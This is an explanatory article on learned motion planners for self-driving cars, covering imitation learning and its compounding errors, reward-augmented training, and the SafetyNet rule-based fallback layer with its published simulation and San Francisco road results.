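# Learned motion planners in self-driving cars: safety layers, fallbacks and the evidence for them

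## How a planner learns from human driving and why it fails

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car for part or all of a trip. It usually works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. A perception system turns the recordings into a description of the scene, including the lanes, the color of each traffic light, and the position and speed of each car, cyclist and pedestrian. A prediction system estimates where those road users will go next. The motion planner uses this information and the route to choose the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. A controller works out the steering, throttle and braking needed to follow that path, and the cycle repeats several times a second.

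The planner outputs a trajectory, a sequence of planned states at fixed time steps. In *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan*, Pini, Perone and colleagues (2022) describe each state by its position, heading, speed, acceleration, path curvature and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes). In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, used ten points 0.2 seconds apart, so each trajectory covers two seconds.

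For a long time, engineers wrote planners by hand as rules and search procedures. A learned planner replaces most of that with a neural network trained on driving data. The usual reason for the change is that nobody can write a rule for every event on a city street, whereas a network can improve as the fleet collects more examples (Niendorf and Agon, *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, 2021). Niendorf and Agon's company, Woven Planet (now Woven by Toyota), made such a network the default planner on its test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto.

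How much a planner's mistake matters depends on whether a human can step in. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the commonly used levels of driving automation. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and controls speed, but a human remains the driver and must watch the road throughout. In a Level 4 car, the software does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. It must also bring the car to a safe stop when it can't go on, without relying on a human. Developers normally test Level 4 cars with a safety driver, a trained person in the car who can take over at once. An alert safety driver may intervene before a dangerous trajectory causes harm, but when there is no safety driver, only other software can stop the car from following it.

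### Fitting a network to recorded trajectories

Imitation learning starts from logs. Each training example pairs a scene, as the perception system described it, with the trajectory that the human driver then drove. The network proposes a trajectory for the same scene, and a loss function measures how far the two lie apart. Leaving out some refinements, Pini and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \tau_t - \hat{\tau}_t \rVert_1$$

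where $\tau_t$ is the planned state at step $t$ and $\hat{\tau}_t$ is the recorded one. The double bars add up the absolute differences. If the planned position at some step lies 0.3 metres to the left of the human's and 0.1 metres behind it, the position error at that step adds 0.4 to the loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters, over and over, to bring the average loss down. Researchers call this plain form of imitation behaviour cloning.

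Pini and colleagues trained a network on 270 hours of driving. It proposes several trajectories per scene, each with a probability, and the loss applies only to the one that best matches the recording. Several are needed because a driver waiting to turn across traffic may reasonably go or stay. A network that must output one trajectory for both kinds of recording tends towards the average, which is to creep into the oncoming lane.

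This loss has no term for crashes. It penalises a plan that is half a metre too close to an empty verge exactly as much as one that is half a metre too close to a cyclist. The network can learn about danger only indirectly, from data in which human drivers mostly avoided it.

### Small deviations that grow

Suppose the network plans a path ten centimetres too far to the right. The next scene then differs slightly from the recordings, in which the human drivers kept to the middle of the lane, so the next plan is a little less reliable, and the one after that is less reliable still. Eventually the car is in a situation that does not appear in the recordings, and the network has not been trained to handle it.

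Ordinary supervised learning rests on the assumption that test cases come from the same source as the training cases and that one answer does not affect the next question. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation violates this, and they derived a guarantee that worsens with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the result like this. Let $T$ be the number of decisions in a task, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy $\pi$ picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ in a situation that the expert meets. Then the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

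$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound contains $T$ squared because there are $T$ occasions for a first mistake, each with probability around $\epsilon$, and a single mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. If a planner makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions, the extra cost can reach 1 over ten seconds ($T = 100$) and 100 over a hundred seconds ($T = 1{,}000$). If mistakes stayed isolated, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.1. The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the cost does grow this way.

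Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples. The learned policy drives, the expert labels every situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken, and the new pairs join the training set. Then the policy trains again on everything collected so far, and the process repeats. After enough rounds the best of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

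which grows linearly with $T$ if $u$ stays small. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy over the situations that the learners themselves visited, so it need not be as low as $\epsilon$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a slight drift in an empty lane, $u$ is small. For a late brake behind a stopped lorry the expert inherits a situation that nobody can rescue, and in the worst case $u$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the improvement disappears. DAgger is also awkward to run on a street, because somebody has to let an unfinished planner make its mistakes there. Ross and colleagues tested it on steering in a racing game.

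*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can reach linear rather than quadratic growth without any interaction if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network by how little probability it gave to the expert's action. The proof needs one policy reused at every step (true of most planners), a deterministic expert, and an expert whom the network could in principle represent exactly. Human drivers fit the last two conditions badly, because they differ from one another and react to things that a perception system may not pass on. For experts who behave randomly, the paper found that quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable.

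Continuous actions make the problem worse. The classic bound counts disagreements, and a steering angle of 2.01 degrees disagrees with one of 2.00 degrees, so for a real controller $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured distances between actions instead. They constructed tasks in which disturbances die out by themselves, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on expert data does worse in use than in training, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. A factor of 1.05 per step comes to about 130 over a hundred steps. The construction uses two systems in which copying the expert well in one destabilises the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell them apart. They also prove that if the system may be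 unstable, no method that learns only from expert trajectories can avoid this exponential growth.

These are constructed worst cases and don't predict how a car will perform. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot, also with continuous actions, and its shortfall against the expert did not grow with the length of the task. But the theory does establish that a small error on recorded driving does not, in general, guarantee a small error on the road. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the blow-up in error if the expert's own trajectories are spread out enough around the usual path. Most practical remedies are ways of getting that spread.

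### Copying the wrong cue

A planner can closely match the recordings and still have learned the wrong reason for an action, which researchers call causal confusion. Bansal and colleagues saw this at stop signs. Their network's inputs included the car's own motion over the past eight seconds. In the recordings, a car about to stop at a sign is already slowing down, so the network could predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. On the road, the past motion comes from the network's own earlier plans, so nothing starts the slowing and the car never stops.

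More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the car slows before it stops in all of them. Bansal and colleagues blanked out the past motion in half the training examples, so the network had to learn to predict the stop from other inputs. They then ran 20 simulated scenarios with and without the stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the planner behaved correctly in every one. This is good evidence about those two cues, but a street has many more, and each needs its own test.

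The problem persists in later designs. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey planners that are trained jointly with perception and turn camera images into a trajectory. They warn that these models may rely on the car's own speed or the route signal and make too little use of the images.

### Dangers that recordings hardly contain

Niendorf and Agon give a mild example of missing data. Their early planner crossed the inner lane boundary in turns and left the road. They suspected that the training set held too few turns. After they added a dataset of turns, the car stayed centred in its lane.

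That fix works for turns because fleets record many of them. Fleets rarely record a child running out between parked cars or a driver who cuts in and brakes hard, and ChauffeurNet's training data contained no real collisions. Even when the logs include a near miss, they show what one person did in an emergency, which may not have been the best response.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Waymo and Google, measured how much more often an imitation-trained planner fails in difficult driving. The researchers divided more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments and ranked them by difficulty, using a classifier that estimates how likely a planner is to have a collision or near miss in each one. A planner trained on the full dataset hit something or left the road in 4.35% of ordinary test segments and 9.74% of the hardest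 1%. Training on only the hardest 10% of the data reduced the failure rate on the hardest test segments to 5.79%. Training on only the hardest 1% gave a rate of 7.66%, apparently because imitation needs many examples as well as difficult ones.

Pini and colleagues tested a plain learned planner over about 580 simulated miles. It came within 5 centimetres of another road user or 1 centimetre of an obstacle 71 times per 1,000 miles (95% interval 52 to 97). This rate won't transfer to the road, because the planner was their own reconstruction of the network inside SafetyNet, an earlier system from the same company, and recorded traffic does not get out of the way as people do. Still, the rate is far too high for a car with no driver.

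### Why a low error can go with bad driving

An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded scene, compares the planned trajectory with the one the human drove, and moves on to the next recorded scene. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car drives the planned trajectory, and the next scene depends on where the car ends up. Open-loop tests are popular because they are easy to run and repeatable.

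Bansal and colleagues tested the same two models on recorded driving and in closed loop. On 10,000 recorded examples, their pure imitation model predicted the human's path more accurately than their final model, which had extra training against errors. For the closed-loop test, they placed the car off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a curve, in 20 variations. The final model recovered in all 20 and the pure imitation model in none.

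An open-loop test covers only situations that a competent human had already kept under control, so a planner isn't penalized for being unable to recover from a drift. The test also treats one recorded future as the only right answer. As Guan and colleagues note, a logged trajectory is one driver's choice on one occasion, and a planner that passes a parked van with more clearance than that driver did will score worse. The stop-sign shortcut would even help in an open-loop test, since the planner can copy the recorded slowing.

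Many closed-loop simulators replay the other road users from a log, so if the planner brakes where the human did not, the replayed car behind drives into it. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), at the self-driving company Motional, observe in *TreeIRL* that planners trained in such a simulator can become too cautious about rear collisions, while planners trained with simple reactive traffic can disregard that risk. A realistic simulator needs simulated drivers that behave like real ones, which are about as hard to build as the planner.

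### Training on synthetic mistakes

ChauffeurNet was an early attempt to create the missing situations by altering recorded drives. Its training set held about 26 million examples, equal to some 60 days of continuous driving, but the pure imitation model still got stuck behind parked cars or drove into them. Bansal and colleagues therefore altered recorded trajectories. They moved the midpoint of each one by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the heading there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point and the original start and end. This gave the network examples of a car out of place and a path that brings it back. They discarded curves too sharp to drive and gave the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight, so that the planner would not learn to swerve.

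Some altered trajectories ran into other vehicles or off the road, and Bansal and colleagues kept those. They added loss terms for any overlap between the car's predicted outline and other objects or non-road surface. For collisions the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} B(x,y)\cdot \mathrm{Obj}(x,y)$$

on an overhead image of $W \times H$ pixels, where $B$ is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel and $\mathrm{Obj}$ is 1 wherever another road user is. With unaltered recordings this term would soon have nothing left to correct, because a network that copies safe driving seldom predicts an overlap. Finally, they switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, so that on those the network answered only to the terms about the surroundings.

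In 20 variations of passing a parked car, the final model collided in 10%, while the other versions collided about half the time. In some variations the car approached too fast for any driver to get past, so the 10% isn't an absolute score. In the test of recovering from a bad position, the altered trajectories alone raised the success rate from zero to 50%, and the last versions reached 100%. When following a slow car, the final model twice tried to swing round it and grazed the left edge of the road, and a version that merely gave imitation less weight did better. The planner also drove a real car through turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues nonetheless judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planners, and expected that highly interactive manoeuvres such as merging would need reinforcement learning.

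### Adding a reward to imitation

Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error. The planner drives in a simulator, a reward function scores its driving, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This directly addresses two of the failures above, because the planner trains in situations that its own actions produced and collisions lower its score. However, it is hard to write a reward function for good driving.

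Lu and colleagues avoided most of that difficulty by leaving ordinary good driving to imitation. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises a weighted sum:

$$G(\pi) + \lambda\, I(\pi)$$

Here $G(\pi)$ is the total reward that the planner $\pi$ can expect over time, with later rewards counting for less. The imitation part $I(\pi)$ is the average logarithm of the probability that the planner gives to the actions in the human recordings, so it rises as the planner makes those actions more likely. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The reward is a crude measure that is zero as long as the car keeps at least a metre from other vehicles and from the road edge, and falls as the car gets closer. Both parts guide the planner where recordings are plentiful, but in unfamiliar situations the reward provides most of the guidance.

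They compared BC-SAC with plain cloning, with reinforcement learning alone, and with a closed-loop form of imitation called MGAIL, which practises in the simulator but has no explicit penalty for crashing. These are the results after training on the hardest tenth of the data, where a failure is any collision or departure from the road within a ten-second segment:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
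|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the headline result, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest segments. It had 55% fewer than plain cloning on the same segments. Its advantage over MGAIL disappears across all segments, and when both methods were trained on the full dataset, MGAIL had a clearly lower failure rate (2.48% against 3.35%). Part of BC-SAC's gain may also come from caution, because it covered less ground, and a car that travels less far in ten seconds meets fewer hazards. However, Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety, while a large one made safety worse.

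The other vehicles in these tests repeated their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by type. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed vehicle ran into the planner's car after the planner had departed from the recorded drive. Some of those collisions would not happen with drivers who react. BC-SAC drove off the road less often than MGAIL (2 against 8) and clipped fewer objects (8 against 16), but it had 7 collisions from straying into another lane, where MGAIL had none. The reward contained nothing about lanes or traffic rules. Even so, failing in 2.81% of ten-second segments means roughly one failure every six minutes of driving. The experiment shows that a reward helps most in situations with few recordings, but it doesn't show that the planner is fit to drive alone.

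### Closed-loop training in 2025 and 2026

In self-play, one policy controls the planner's car and every other car in the simulation. Tomov and colleagues report that Gigaflow, a recent system trained this way at very large scale, beat the previous best results on several driving benchmarks. Self-play eases the simulator problem described above, because the simulated traffic improves along with the planner. But these simulated drivers may not behave like people on a real street, and a benchmark run in simulation can't show whether they do.

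Motional's earlier planner, DriveIRL, used a learned score to pick the most human-like trajectory from a set of candidates, and the safety driver had to take over several times on the road in Las Vegas. For Motional's later planner, TreeIRL, Tomov and colleagues kept the learned score but generated the candidates with a tree search that simulates the outcome of each manoeuvre. They tested it over more than 500 miles of real driving around Las Vegas and report the best overall balance of safety, progress and comfort among the planners they compared. TreeIRL handles lane following and keeping a distance, which are a small part of driving, and its safety comes largely from the search rather than from better imitation.

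Training on disturbed trajectories is an older practice that now has theoretical support. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations prevents errors from growing exponentially, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. The noise pushes the system in the directions where a learner's errors would grow, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. This avoids repeated rounds of DAgger-style labelling. On a simulated humanoid robot, adding noise worked more reliably than the interactive methods. ChauffeurNet's altered trajectories follow the same logic, but their weakness is that a curve-fitting routine, not a human driver, produced the recoveries.

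Zhang and colleagues also show that executing several planned actions before taking a new observation can stop errors from compounding, if the system is stable by itself. This is of limited use in a car, because a planner that takes observations less often also detects a pedestrian later.

Guan and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to June 2026, still describe human recordings as the most scalable source of training data and plain cloning as fragile once the car departs from those recordings. They see reinforcement learning as a complement, most useful for interaction and for recovery from the planner's own errors. They cite Fail2Drive, a test that pairs familiar scenes with altered versions, in which strong planners did much worse on the altered scenes even though their average scores had shown no sign of this weakness. Guan and colleagues also caution against comparing scores from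 different test protocols, so it is hard to tell how much of the apparent progress since 2022 comes from better planners.

### No bound on the worst case

All of these methods improve an average. The imitation loss is an average over recorded scenes, the reward is an average over simulated ones, and even the DAgger guarantee concerns expected cost. A low average limits how often large errors can occur in scenes like those in training, but not how large an error can be in any one scene. It also doesn't apply to kinds of scenes that training never included. A failure in one scene in a million barely changes the average, whether the car stops awkwardly or kills a pedestrian.

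Penalizing collisions during training doesn't guarantee that a planner will avoid them, because the penalty is only one term in a sum. Training can lower the total by improving accuracy in some scenes even if the collision penalty rises slightly in another. Pini and colleagues note that models can still predict colliding trajectories after training with collision losses. Retraining can also fix one failure and worsen another. The final ChauffeurNet model handled parked cars better, but slow cars worse, than a version trained with different loss weights. Testing may miss the remaining failures because it covers only a sample of driving situations. Even a perfect score on the 10,000 ordinary segments that Lu and colleagues used would cover only about 28 hours of driving.

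To ensure that every trajectory stays within a limit, a system has to check each one while the car is driving. Lu and colleagues leave explicit safety constraints to future work and note that their planner could run with a fallback layer on top. Niendorf and Agon already had a modest version of such a layer on the road in 2021. Their network planned the approach to a red light, and a few hand-written rules moved the stopping point back if it was too close.

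## Checking one trajectory and replacing it: SafetyNet

A simple safety layer tests the learned planner's trajectory before the car drives it, and keeps a substitute ready in case the test fails. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, described a complete system of this kind and drove it through San Francisco. Their team, Level 5, began as the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Lyft, and Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet completed its purchase of the team in July 2021 (Woven Planet, 2021). The team's name is unrelated to the SAE levels. SafetyNet is now of historical interest, but its design is easy to follow, and the team published results for the same network with and without the layer.

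A conventional planner scores many trajectories with a hand-written formula and drives the one with the best score. Engineers must balance comfort, safety and progress in that formula and readjust it for each new kind of situation. Vitelli and colleagues argue that it takes far less work to write down what a car must not do, such as hit an obstacle or turn more sharply than it physically can. They therefore let a network make the driving decisions and wrote rules only for rejecting and replacing its trajectories.

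### How the network makes its proposal

The network receives the road users that the perception system has found, with their sizes and recent positions, along with the map, the traffic lights, fixed obstacles and the route. For every time step it outputs a curvature $k$ and a jerk $j$, and a small motion model works out where these would take the car:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \quad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \quad \dot{\theta} = kv, \quad \dot{v} = a, \quad \dot{a} = j$$

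$x$ and $y$ give the car's position, $\theta$ is its heading, $v$ its speed and $a$ its acceleration, and a dot means the rate of change. For example, on a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the curvature is 1/20, so at 10 m/s the heading changes by half a radian (about 29 degrees) per second. The model keeps these values within the car's limits. This prevents the network from proposing a path in which the car jumps sideways, though it can still propose a dangerous one.

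Training uses the standard imitation loss on positions and headings, plus penalties for high curvature and jerk. The training data includes disturbed recordings, as in ChauffeurNet, but the loss omits ChauffeurNet's collision term.

### What the checker tests

The checker labels a proposal infeasible if it fails any check, and feasible otherwise. Some checks apply fixed bounds to the car's own motion at each step. They cover the jerk and acceleration along the path, the sideways acceleration, the curvature, the rate at which the curvature changes, and the steering jerk (that rate multiplied by the speed). The team obtained the bounds from tests with real vehicles, then usually lowered the limits on jerk and acceleration for comfort, so the checker can reject a trajectory just for being uncomfortable.

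The legal checks reject any trajectory that runs a red light or stop sign, takes another road user's right of way, or leaves the drivable surface.

A separate prediction module forecasts where each road user will be, and the collision check looks for overlaps between those positions and the car's planned ones. The checker also tests the distance to other vehicles along the lane, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) and the time headway (the gap divided by the car's own speed). A car travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres behind a van doing 8 m/s, has a time to collision of 7.5 seconds and a headway of 1.5 seconds. Vitelli and colleagues don't publish the checker's thresholds.

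### Choosing the substitute

If the proposal passes, the car drives it. If it fails, the layer generates a set of candidates that follow the lane. Some hold a speed, some keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some are emergency stops. The same checker tests each one, and the layer selects the acceptable candidate that is closest to the network's proposal:

$$\tau = \underset{\tau^i}{\operatorname{argmin}} \lVert \bar{\tau} - \tau^i \rVert_2$$

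Here $\bar{\tau}$ is the proposal, $\tau^i$ is a candidate, and argmin means the candidate with the smallest L2 distance to the proposal. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all time steps.

Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s, the light is red, and the stop line is 25 metres ahead. The network's proposed trajectory holds this speed and would cross the line after 2.5 seconds, so the checker rejects it. A candidate that also holds 10 m/s fails for the same reason. Two braking candidates pass. Braking at 2.08 m/s² stops the car after 24 metres, and braking at 6 m/s² stops it after 8.3 metres.

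| Time | Proposal: hold speed | Brake at 2.08 m/s² | Brake at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10.0 m | 9.0 m | 7.0 m |
| 2 s | 20.0 m | 15.8 m | 8.3 m |
| 3 s | 30.0 m | 20.6 m | 8.3 m |
| 4 s | 40.0 m | 23.4 m | 8.3 m |

Measured on these four positions, the distances from the proposal are

$$\sqrt{1.04^2 + 4.16^2 + 9.36^2 + 16.64^2} \approx 19.6 \text{ m}$$

for the gentle stop and

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 11.67^2 + 21.67^2 + 31.67^2} \approx 40.2 \text{ m}$$

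for the hard one, so the car drives the gentle stop. The example is simplified. A real candidate would build up its braking gradually, and the published formula compares whole states, including speed and heading, without giving weights for adding metres to radians. At the next planning cycle the network makes a new proposal. If that one brakes for the light, it passes, and the network is driving again.

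The formula has no term for a safety margin. A candidate that stopped at 24.9 metres would be chosen over the one that stops at 24, because it is closer to the rejected proposal. Safety depends entirely on the checks, so engineers who want a metre of clearance at the line must write a check that requires it.

How far ahead the checker checks the trajectory also matters. If it checked only two seconds ahead, it would accept the proposal to hold speed, because the car would then be at 20 metres, still short of the line. Stopping in the remaining 5 metres would require braking at 10 m/s², about the most that good tyres can deliver on a dry road.

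The published list of candidates includes no lane changes or swerves, so if the checker rejects a path around a double-parked lorry, the car will probably have to slow down or stop behind the lorry. Vitelli and colleagues don't describe what happens if every candidate fails.

### Results in simulation

The team recorded 380 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, cut it into 25-second scenes, and used 300 hours for training and 80 for testing. In each test scene, the simulated car drove its own trajectories for the full 25 seconds. The other road users followed their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a collision. The team counted a gap of less than 5 centimetres to a road user, a fixed obstacle or the road boundary as a collision.

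These are the events per 1,000 simulated miles:

| Event | What counts | Network alone | With the safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Gap under 5 cm | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | No collision, but under 25 cm from a road user, under 1.5 s to collision or under 1 s of headway | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Discomfort braking | Jerk below −5 m/s³ | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | More than 5 m/s slower than the recorded car, and behind it | 213.9 | 277.0 |

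With the safety layer, collisions fell by 95%, from one every 11 miles to one every 217. Both runs used the same network and scenes, so the layer accounts for the difference, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. The exact rate with the layer is less certain, because Vitelli and colleagues give neither the number of simulated miles nor an error range. If the car averaged 15 miles an hour over the 80 test hours, it covered 1,200 miles and had only five or six collisions. The true rate could then easily be half or twice the reported one.

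Close calls fell by only 40%. Some of the remaining ones may be events that would have been collisions without the checker, since an event counts as a close call only if there was no collision. Discomfort braking fell sharply, probably because the checker rejects trajectories that exceed its comfort limits before the car drives them.

The simulation is lenient in two ways. Its scenes contain only what the perception system recorded. If that system missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent from both the checker's input and the simulated street, so the simulator can't count a collision with them. The simulated traffic also slows down to avoid the car, whereas on a real road a car that slows unexpectedly relies on the driver behind to react. The test therefore probably understates the danger of braking without good reason, which matters when interpreting the rise in passiveness that Vitelli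 and colleagues regard as necessary to reduce collisions.

### Results by amount of training data

Vitelli and colleagues also trained the network on smaller datasets. In the open-loop test, the average error at four seconds fell from 2.52 metres with 5 hours of data to 1.53 with 50 and 1.22 with 150. Doubling the data to 300 hours reduced the error by another 4 centimetres, to 1.18 metres.

In closed loop without the safety layer, networks trained on less than 50 hours of data were unstable. They collided much more often, left the route or sometimes did not move. The network trained on 300 hours followed the route reliably and collided less, but still had the 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles shown in the table. Passiveness stopped falling as training data increased, which the team attributed to causal confusion.

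Vitelli and colleagues found that, with the layer switched on, safety and comfort events were close to zero at every amount of training data. "Close to zero" understates 45 close calls per 1,000 miles, but the pattern is clear. They conclude that the layer makes it safe to deploy even immature networks, and that this speeds up development.

The simulation supports a weaker conclusion. If a bad network's trajectories fail the checks most of the time, the car mostly follows the rule-based candidates, and a low collision rate is then little evidence about the network. Vitelli and colleagues don't report how often the layer overrode the networks with less training. They tested only the network trained on 300 hours on the road.

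### What caused the overrides

In simulation, the main causes of an override were a trajectory that left the drivable surface, predicted contact with another road user, too small a gap to one, excessive steering jerk and contact with a fixed obstacle. The motion model already cuts off impossible values, but the limits that Vitelli and colleagues list for it cover curvature and not how fast curvature changes, so a proposal may stay within them and still turn the wheel too abruptly.

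The team then reviewed failures by hand and traced several to the network's training. The network cut corners too closely and took too little account of the size of large vehicles, as if all vehicles were about the same size. In one example, it planned a path into a bus, and the safety layer replaced that path.

Near traffic lights, the network sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic. Vitelli and colleagues attribute this to the disturbed recordings used in training to counter drift. The override log helped engineers find the fault, which is a useful by-product of the design, but it only records faults that some check covers.

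### A reconstruction with weaker results

A year later, Pini and colleagues, at the same company, compared their own planner with SafetyNet. They had no access to the original implementation, so they rebuilt the safety layer and added it to the rebuilt network described earlier. The layer reduced contacts per 1,000 simulated miles from 71 to 42, a fall of 41%, compared with 95% in the original study. The 95% interval for the new figure (28 to 63) overlaps with the interval for the network alone. Close calls fell from 116 to 75. Discomfort braking, which had dropped by 92% in the original study, rose from 45 to 284, and passiveness rose from 85 to 737.

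Part of the difference arises because the original network often braked harshly, which gave the layer a lot to remove, whereas the rebuilt one braked fairly smoothly. The definitions also vary a little, since Pini and colleagues used a smaller gap for fixed obstacles and didn't mention road boundaries. They were also proposing a rival design, so they had less reason to tune the old one.

Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. In a simpler simulator, Pini and colleagues replayed the recorded drives unchanged and still counted close to 100 events per 1,000 miles, including contacts and close calls. They attribute this to localization errors, which can make the outlines of the car and another road user appear to overlap. A checker that tests for overlaps would brake for these false ones too, which may explain some of the harsh braking.

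Even so, the reconstruction shows that SafetyNet's layout alone does not produce the 95%. The benefit and the drawbacks both depend on the thresholds, the candidate trajectories and the quality of the predictions, and Vitelli and colleagues published few of those details.

### On the road in San Francisco

The road test covered more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers supervising. The car followed lanes, merged, yielded to pedestrians and moved around parked cars. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time.

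The network's trajectories passed the checks for about 92% of the time, which Vitelli and colleagues take as confirmation that it drives safely more than 90% of the time. But the checks may miss some dangers, and they may reject harmless trajectories, for instance for exceeding a comfort limit. The share of time is also a poor measure of how often something serious happened, because an override at a red light could last as long as the light stays red, while one that prevents a crash could be over in a second.

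The published account leaves out most of what would help to judge the test. It doesn't say how many overrides there were, what caused them on the road or how often the safety drivers took over. A takeover would be the best sign that both the network and the layer had failed. The account also doesn't compare the system with a conventional planner on the same streets. The test was also very short, at 150 miles. Even at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would have about an even chance of driving that far without one.

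Niendorf and Agon describe an evaluation system that learned from the safety drivers' disengagements and notes, but they give no totals. An older figure for the fleet comes from Automotive World's *Beyond disengagements and miles how to measure autonomous vehicle safety*, which reports that Lyft's cars covered 42,930 miles in California in 2019, with 38.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles. That figure doesn't measure SafetyNet's performance, because the team's cars didn't drive autonomously in San Francisco until mid-2020, according to Woven by Toyota's *Navigating San Francisco in Full Autonomy* (2021).

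### How far the word "guarantee" holds

Vitelli and colleagues claim "safety and legality guarantees" for the system, including collision avoidance. Their own results show that this is not a guarantee in the ordinary sense, because the simulated car still had 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles with the layer on.

Vitelli and colleagues also show a failure from simulation. The last proposal that passed the checks had brought the car close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed. The layer switched to a fallback trajectory, but a fallback has to start from the car's current position, and this one did not leave a comfortable gap to the other vehicle. They give two reasons for failures like this. The layer did not limit how close the car could come to a lane boundary, and it did not fully allow for uncertainty about what other road users would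 do.

SafetyNet describes the problem as one of implementation. That is fair for the lane boundary, since engineers can add a rule, but the dependence on predictions is part of the design. Suppose the car plans a left turn that will take 4 seconds, and an oncoming car is 60 metres from the point where their paths cross. If the prediction module expects the oncoming car to keep to 10 m/s, its predicted arrival is after 6 seconds, and the checker approves the turn with 2 seconds to spare. If the other driver instead speeds up and averages 15 m/s, the oncoming car arrives after 4 seconds, just as the turn ends. The checker has applied its rule correctly in both cases. By the time the forecast changes, the turning car may already be across the oncoming lane, where an emergency stop would be dangerous.

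The layer therefore guarantees that the car will not drive a trajectory that breaks one of the rules, provided that the perception system has described the scene correctly, the other road users move as predicted and at least one candidate passes. These conditions are fairly easy to meet for a red-light rule such as Niendorf and Agon's, because the stop line is on the map and doesn't move. The main risk is misreading the light. For a rule against hitting a cyclist or another car, most of the danger is that one of the conditions won't hold. Some other designs state what they assume about road users and prove that accepted trajectories are safe under those assumptions. SafetyNet has no such proof, and Vitelli and colleagues say they were not proposing a comprehensive safety framework.

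### What became of the team and the design

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists Woven Planet's North American arm as one of 30 companies that had a permit in March 2025 to test in the state with a safety driver. The company was not among the six that could test without one, or the three with permission to deploy.

Toyota has since turned to Waymo's software for driverless taxis. Toyota (2026) announced that it will build bZ4X electric cars with Waymo's driving system, with tests in Japan from 2027 and use in the United Kingdom and other markets planned for later years. The first operations will involve a small number of cars, according to CNA's *Toyota, Waymo to test autonomous bZ4Xs in Japan in 2027*. Woven by Toyota, the parent company of the former Level 5 team, still works on automated driving. When Toyota and Waymo reached their preliminary agreement,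 it expected to play "a key enabling role" (*Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward*, 2025), and it has since announced further development within the collaboration (Woven by Toyota, 2026).

Outside researchers have had little chance to check the results. Vitelli and colleagues promised to release the code for the network and a reference version of the fallback layer. Woven Planet's *Welcome to L5Kit*, a page for the team's public code library, has a news list that includes two later planners, one of them by Pini and colleagues, but not SafetyNet. A notice on the page marks the library as discontinued.

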